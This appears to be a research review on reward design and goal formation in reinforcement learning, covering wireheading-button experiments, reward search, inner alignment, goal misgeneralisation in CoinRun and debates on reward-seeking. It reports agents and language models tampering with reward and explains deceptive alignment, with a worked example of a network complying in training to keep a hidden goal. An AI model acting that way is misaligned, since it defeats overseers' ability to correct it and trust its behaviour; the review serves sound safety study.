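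The agent also had three needs, each relieved by a different action: seeing a new view, picking up an object, and opening or closing a door. In KeyCorridor, only picking up the key and opening the locked door relieved the last two. All three needs began at 0.5 and grew at every step. The agent learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Each agent trained for two million steps.

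Metoyer then turned an action that normally does nothing into a button that set every need to zero. Pressing it at the start of an episode gave the agent the full reward of 0.75 at once. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, this is input tampering, because the button changes the needs that the reward function takes as input, not the function itself.

Each setting had 20 training runs with different random seeds, and Metoyer compared the same seeds with and without the button. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in an average of at least 90 per cent of episodes over the last tenth of training. *Normalisation* here means rescaling the advantages within each small training batch to a common size.

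| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved with button | Solved without button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Across the four DoorKey settings, agents solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with the button and 71 of 80 without it.

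The nine failures without the button came from what Metoyer calls *farming*, a reward cycle in the world. These agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again, which relieved one need each time that need grew back. Farming became more common as the needs grew faster, from none of 20 runs at a growth rate of 1/160 to 18 of 20 at 1/30. In replays at a still faster rate, farming agents did poorly, averaging needs-based returns below −1.2, because their other two needs stayed close to the maximum. No agent was still farming at the end of training in KeyCorridor, or in DoorKey with normalisation off.

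Agents with the button acted almost at random, rather than pressing it compulsively like the rats. A random policy would press it on about 14 per cent of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6 to 10 per cent of steps when their needs grew slowly, and on 19 to 27 per cent when their needs grew fast. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent. Metoyer concludes that PPO failed to learn the task, and that it would be less accurate to say it was "learning to tamper".

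### The best policy still finishes the task

An unsuccessful episode earns no core reward, so its total can't exceed 0.75. Finishing DoorKey in 17 steps earns a core reward of about 0.98, but fast-growing needs could reduce the total. Metoyer therefore found the shortest solution for 200 layouts of each task and replayed it with the needs included, adding button presses and, in some versions, an extra pick-up of the key.

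On every layout, at every growth rate used in training, at least one successful route earned more than 0.75. In DoorKey with the button, the best route that used the button involved pressing it once or twice and then finishing, which earned a discounted total of at least 1.46. The trained agents earned about 0.7, nearly all of it from their needs. They collected more than 90 per cent of the ceiling but missed the larger reward for finishing.

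This separates the result from most earlier cases of wireheading. A language model that grades itself gets more reward by inflating its grades, so a perfect optimiser would inflate them too. A perfect optimiser of Metoyer's reward would press the button briefly and go on to the goal, which is an acceptable policy, but PPO didn't find it. However, Metoyer ran the check after the experiments, on a sample of layouts, and assumed an agent that sees the whole maze, whereas the trained agents saw only a seven-by-seven area.

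This may be partly because pressing the button shrinks the other rewards. At the start of an episode, picking up the key relieves a need of 0.5 and gives a reward of 0.25. If the agent pressed the button ten steps earlier and needs grow by 1/160 per step, the need is only 0.0625 and the reward is about 0.004. An agent that occasionally presses the button therefore loses most of the reward that guided other agents to the key and the door.

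Metoyer offers a further explanation but did not test it. A near-random policy presses about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode, so it already collects most of the maximum reward available from pressing. Relief is much more frequent than success, and normalisation may let it overwhelm the reward for success. The training logs fit this account. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents reached the goal at least once, half of them within about 27,000 steps. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had begun to learn the task before losing it.

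### Worse than no signal, until pressing has a price

With normalisation on, agents trained on the core reward alone solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the needs-based reward raised this to 20, and adding the button as well cut it to 1. In KeyCorridor, all 20 runs succeeded on the core reward alone, and none succeeded with both the needs-based reward and the button. With normalisation off, agents trained on the core reward alone never solved DoorKey, so those runs can't show whether agents with the button did worse than agents without needs.

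Metoyer then charged the agent for each press, in DoorKey with slow-growing needs and normalisation on.

| Price per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

Penalizing each button press works because the total penalty has no upper limit. At 0.1 per press, a random policy's 91 presses would incur a penalty of 9.1, about twelve times the most reward that the needs can provide. At 0.01 per press, the total would be 0.91, and agents with that penalty pressed only about 27 times per episode, for a total of 0.27. Even the 0.1 penalty didn't fully remove the harm, since agents learned more slowly than they did without a button.

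To penalize tampering, the designer has to know which action tampers with the signal and must apply the penalty somewhere the agent can't reset. In this experiment, the penalty was subtracted from the core reward. A designer who knows which action tampers with the signal could also stop rewarding the agent for pressing the button. Everitt and colleagues discuss rewards computed from the agent's whole history of actions and observations. Such a reward could count relief only when the agent had picked up the key or opened the door.

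Metoyer registered 23 hypotheses before training, and 9 failed. Metoyer wrongly expected the agents to keep pressing at a penalty of 0.1 and mostly fail the task. Metoyer also expected needs that grow back to speed up learning by creating urgency, but agents whose needs never grew back learned about as fast. The benefit therefore seems to have come from rewarding the agents once for the key and once for the door, subgoals that a person had chosen. The main result is too large to be chance, but it comes from one author, two small grid worlds and essentially one configuration of PPO. Metoyer didn't vary the setting that encourages random behaviour, which might matter a great deal for agents that ended up acting at random.

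### A search for better drives

A person designed the needs in that study. In a follow-up preprint, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) asked whether rewards found by search, as in the optimal reward problem, would hold up better. Each candidate reward had four needs, tied to seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. Each need had a weight, an amount of relief per event and a growth rate, for twelve numbers in all.

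One search used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that samples candidates and shifts its sampling towards the better ones, while the other drew candidates at random. Each search tried 120 candidates, and each candidate was used to train three agents on DoorKey and three on UnlockPickup, another task with a key and a door. The two searches took 1,560 training runs, including retests of the three best candidates from each. The score was the agents' average success rate over all of training, so faster learning counted as well as final success.

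Metoyer then tested the winner of each search with 20 new seeds per task. The tasks included a harder version of KeyCorridor that the searches had never used. The table gives average success over training, with the number of runs that solved the task in brackets.

| Reward | KeyCorridor (held out) | DoorKey | UnlockPickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core reward alone | 0.004 (0) | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) |
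| Core reward plus novelty bonus | 0.064 (0) | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) |
| Core reward plus random-search winner | 0.298 (0) | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) |
| Core reward plus CMA-ES winner | 0.457 (4) | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) |
| Core reward plus hand-designed needs | 0.768 (20) | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) |

The CMA-ES winner clearly helped on the held-out task, though only 4 of its 20 runs solved it. All 20 runs with the hand-designed reward from the first study solved it, but that reward had help from a person, since two of its three needs responded only to picking up the key and opening the locked door. The searched reward is given only for the first door or box of any kind, so an agent may use it up on an ordinary door. Metoyer suggests this explanation but has not tested it. On UnlockPickup, where both rewards used general events, the searched one did much better.

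Two registered predictions failed. The CMA-ES winner didn't reliably beat the random-search winner on either training task. During the search, all three CMA-ES finalists had scored higher than all three random-search finalists, but the order reversed when Metoyer retested them on new seeds.

The last experiment gave agents trained with the CMA-ES winner a free reset button in DoorKey. Before running it, Metoyer used the reward's weights (0.554, 0.632, 0.966 and 0.406) to predict a collapse. Each need starts at 0.5, so pressing the button at the start gives a reward of a quarter of the sum of the weights, about 0.64. Average success fell from 0.829 without the button to 0.136 with it, and solved runs fell from 20 to 4. The agents did worse than those trained on the core reward alone, though that comparison used different seeds. As in the first study, they collected almost all the reward available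 from their needs while acting largely at random.

### Searching with the exploit present

None of the search's environments had a reset, so the search did not penalize rewards that an agent could exploit through one. Metoyer recommends selecting rewards in environments that include the exploits designers can foresee, and across tasks that differ more in structure.

That could fix the known problem, because the same family of rewards includes some that never reward pressing the button. Suppose picking things up and opening doors each have a weight of 0.5, seeing new views has a weight of 0, and dropping things has a weight of −1. Suppose also that drops give no relief and needs do not grow back. If one event is enough to clear a need, picking up the key and opening the door each give a reward of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Pressing the button at the start gives 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.5 − 1) = 0, and pressing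 it after picking up the key gives −0.125. An early press would still eliminate the rewards for the key and the door, so the search would have to check whether PPO learns well with such a reward.

A search does make that check, because it scores rewards by training agents on them. The reward in Metoyer's first study would have passed an analysis of its best policy, but it would have scored badly in a search that included the button. But the result holds only for the learner used in the search, and a different algorithm might fail with a reward that works with PPO.

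The search also can't penalise an exploit that its agents never find. If the button were behind a door that agents rarely opened during training, the search could still select a vulnerable reward. Even a reward that resists one button may fail with a slightly different one. The weights in the example work only because the button clears all the needs at once. If another button cleared only the needs for picking things up and opening doors, pressing it at the start of an episode would give the agent a reward of 0.25.

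## Goals the agent acquires, as distinct from its rewards

Suppose a designer gives the cup-carrying robot a bonus each time it arrives at C, then switches off every reward after training. If the robot still heads for C, reaching C has become a goal of the policy itself. But a policy can collect this bonus throughout training without reaching C becoming a goal, and it can also acquire goals that were never rewarded.

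### The inner alignment argument

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that a policy can acquire the wrong goal even if its reward is right. They call the problem of matching the policy's goal to the training objective *inner alignment*, and the problem of matching that objective to the designers' intentions *outer alignment*. Their argument has five premises.

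Training scores an agent's behaviour, so it can't distinguish between goals that produce the same behaviour. Suppose pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else lights it. An agent that pursues light and one that pursues button presses will act identically, so they will earn the same reward for light. However, training also adjusts the computations behind each action, so the way a network learns may favour one goal over the other.

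*Some trained networks will search for actions that score well on an objective of their own.* Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*. They measure the work of finding a good policy in bits, each of which halves the remaining options. If training can spend *P* bits across *N* different situations, and building an internal search worth *x* bits costs *f*(*x*), each situation gets

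$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

If *P* is 1,000 bits and a ten-bit search uses 200 of them, then with ten situations the search lowers the total for each from 100 bits to 90. With a hundred situations, it raises the total for each from 10 bits to 18, so a greater variety of situations favours search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and it assumes that every situation needs a completely different policy. A network might instead rely on a collection of learned habits and have no single objective.

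Most objectives that fit the training data are proxies for the intended one. A cleaning robot may come to value sweeping dusty floors, and then scatter the dust so that it can sweep again. Proxies can also save computation. A child who dislikes pain doesn't have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later, as it would if it cared only about spreading its genes. Which goal training finds depends on the learning algorithm, so it can't be predicted just by counting the wrong goals that would fit. In some tasks, the intended goal may be the easiest to learn.

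*In new situations, the network stays capable but follows its proxy.* One possible remedy is to train on more varied situations. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to become exponentially harder as the intended goal gets more complex, because training must expose every rival goal that is easier to learn. About a thousand binary descriptions are shorter than 10 bits, and about a million are shorter than 20. But one situation can expose many rivals at once, so the number of situations needed is smaller than the number of rivals.

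*A network that understands its training may hide its goal.* Suppose its goal is to reach corner B, but training rewards reaching corner A. It has two training episodes, followed by three episodes with no further updates. If it goes to B immediately, training changes its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its goal and reaches B in the other three. This behavior is called *deceptive alignment*. It requires the network to have a goal that extends across training updates, know something about what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear when training would encourage such a goal.

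### An agent that ran past the coin

An agent can also acquire the wrong goal without any evidence of internal search. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. They used PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it but still handled the obstacles well, so their skill carried over to the new levels without the intended goal.

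An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. A crude policy that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent, and the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters could explain the difference. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

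Both goals earned the same reward in training, so something else in the learning process had to determine which one the agent acquired. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found evidence that the agent's internal state didn't represent the coin at all.

The agent's policy and value function learned different proxies. The value function gave its highest estimates near the end wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the policy took the agent through it in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, away from the spot that the value function rated highest.

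Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But an agent trained to find cheese in a maze kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the training positions covered quite a large area.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can accept a policy that pursues the wrong goal when few levels distinguish that goal from the intended one. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops at any policy whose average return is within 0.02 of the best. If only 1 per cent of levels distinguish the two goals, a policy that pursues the wrong one everywhere loses at most 0.01 on average, so training can stop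 there.

An alternative to sampling training levels at random is to concentrate on those where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. A policy that comes within 0.02 of the best possible return in its worst level also does so on average over any mix of levels. In grid worlds, existing methods of this kind were more robust than random sampling but still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal. The guarantee also requires that designers can generate the unusual levels and reward the agent correctly in them.

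### Whether denser rewards would help

More frequent rewards don't necessarily rule out more goals. If CoinRun also rewarded each step towards the coin, moving right and moving towards the coin would earn the same reward whenever the coin was at the end of the level. In levels with the coin elsewhere, the agent would lose reward as soon as it ran past the coin, so it could learn of its mistake sooner. A potential-based version of this reward would leave the ranking of policies unchanged, so it could affect only which of the near-best policies the agent learned.

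Simply rewarding a subgoal can make a new goal consistent with the agent's training. Suppose an agent earns 10 for each chest it opens and 1 for each key it collects, in a level with two chests and four keys that ends when the last chest opens. Ignoring discounting, it earns 22 if it takes only the two keys it needs and 24 if it collects all four before opening the last chest, so training favours collecting spare keys.

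The subgoal can also displace the real goal completely. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, an agent waits a long time in an ordinary state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a large reward and returns to the start. If the large reward is 100 and the chance of leaving the ordinary state is 1 in 100 per step, the full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns about 0.97 per step. If a designer mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of 5, the full cycle earns about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5. The best policy for the mistaken reward is therefore to stay in the intermediate state, where the true reward is −1 per step.

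That example concerns the reward function, but an agent can also pursue a means that never earned a reward. In the keys and chests experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

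Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys partly because it finds keys more often than it opens chests. More frequent feedback on the real goal might therefore weaken the proxy's advantage, while a reward for keys might strengthen it. No published experiment seems to test this directly. One could test it by training agents with and without a reward for keys, freezing their policies, and counting the spare keys each collects.

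### Does the agent pursue reward itself?

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that trained agents generally don't pursue reward itself. In policy-gradient methods such as PPO, reward determines how strongly an update reinforces an action, but the policy need not represent reward. If an agent earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever led it to notice the rubbish and pick it up. If the agent later discovers that a person delivers the reward by pressing a button, it has no established tendency to seize the button. It might even avoid pressing it, because doing so would train it to pursue something other than putting rubbish in the bin.

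Turner disputes the argument that selecting policies for high reward should eventually produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the end of a CoinRun level. Theorems about convergence to the best policy don't establish that agents will seek reward either, because they assume far more exploration than real agents carry out. Metoyer's agents, for instance, missed a policy that would have earned about twice as much reward.

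The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports another reply, in which the essayist Gwern says that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest example is an agent that predicts the reward of each plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction. Turner had limited his argument to methods without such planning, so part of the dispute is about which systems matter.

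Language models pose a harder problem for Turner, because they have already read about reward when reinforcement learning begins. He now accepts that training could reinforce their existing thoughts about reward, and he considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. He also argues that most reward hacking is not evidence of reward-seeking, since a model can exploit a task, for example by writing the expected outputs into a program, without valuing the reward. He notes that models in the experiment by Denison and others altered their reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

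Hacker-Opus is stronger evidence against him because it was willing to tamper with its reward function. But its developers deliberately chose vulnerable tasks, and its behaviour doesn't show whether it valued the reward itself or a high score on the task.

### Innate rewards and learned values

Steven Byrnes, the critic of Silver and Sutton's proposal, describes how an agent could come to act against its own reward function. In his account, the human brain has an innate reward function, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. The brain also learns a value function that predicts these rewards. People use its predictions to choose between plans, and the rewards they receive after acting correct the value function.

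A reward can't change a person's learned values if the person never does what would produce it. Many people refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would be rewarding under their innate reward function, but they reject it because of their learned values, so they never experience the reward. Some people with an opioid addiction take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effects and so brings their rewards into line with their values. This is good for the person, but an artificial agent that did the same would be changing its reward function to protect goals its programmers hadn't chosen.

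In 2025 Byrnes called for a research field of *reward function design*. He complains that textbooks spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. A penalty for lying shows why choosing a reward is difficult. A program can apply the penalty only when it detects a lie, so it is in effect a penalty for getting caught. Byrnes expects almost any reward based only on outward behaviour to teach a sufficiently capable agent to deceive. He wants researchers to study rewards that also depend on what the agent is thinking. He believes human social drives work this way, since people can feel proud just by imagining a friend's approval.

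His account of these drives is a hypothesis, and neuroscientists disagree about how much the brain uses reinforcement learning. A reward that depends on an agent's thoughts could also train it to have thoughts that the detector wrongly classifies as right. Even a perfect reward function would not solve the CoinRun problem.

### Animals that wouldn't give up the token

Stimuli that predict food can become rewarding themselves, an effect called *conditioned reinforcement*. In the 1930s John Wolfe found that chimpanzees would work for poker chips that they could exchange for grapes. A chip is valuable because it predicts grapes, and it gradually loses its value if it can no longer be exchanged for them. A value function works in a similar way.

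Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals for shows and advertising, reported cases in 1961 where this correction failed. They taught a raccoon to put coins in a container for food. It learned to give up one coin, but when it had two, it rubbed them together and dipped them into the container, sometimes for minutes, without letting go. A pig that had learned to carry wooden coins to a piggy bank began dropping them and rooting at them on the way. It eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins about two metres, and it didn't earn enough food for the day. Making the pig hungrier didn't stop the habit.

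The Brelands thought the animals had drifted towards instinctive ways of handling food. Raccoons rub and wash their food, and pigs root for it. The cases therefore support the idea that a learner's existing tendencies affect what it comes to do with an intermediate signal, even when this loses it some of the final reward, but they don't show that every subgoal becomes a goal in itself.

A network that starts from random weights has no instincts of this kind. A language model brings habits from its earlier training, so it is a closer comparison, but further training can change those habits directly. If handling tokens lowered the return and the model sometimes tried the alternative, each update would tend to discourage the handling.

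### Drives that outlived their purpose

Evolution favoured people who enjoyed sex and sweet food because those drives helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Now people use contraception and eat enough sugar to harm their health. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to illustrate how a process that selects for one objective can produce minds that pursue others, though they don't expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny.

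Evolution shapes people's goals indirectly, by selecting genes that help build innate rewards and a brain that learns from them. Singh, Lewis and Barto formalised this two-level arrangement, with evolution as the outer search and a lifetime of learning as the inner one. The taste for sugar corresponds to a derived reward that no longer suits its environment. The analogy with evolution is good evidence that derived rewards can become outdated, but weaker evidence about ordinary training, which adjusts the policy itself.

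Developers can also test a system in new environments and change its reward before releasing it, whereas evolution has no foresight. Early humans had no concept of genes, so evolution couldn't easily have made them care about spreading them. A language model may already have a concept of what its developers want, which could make that goal easier to learn. But it may also understand that it is in training, which is one of the conditions for deceptive alignment.
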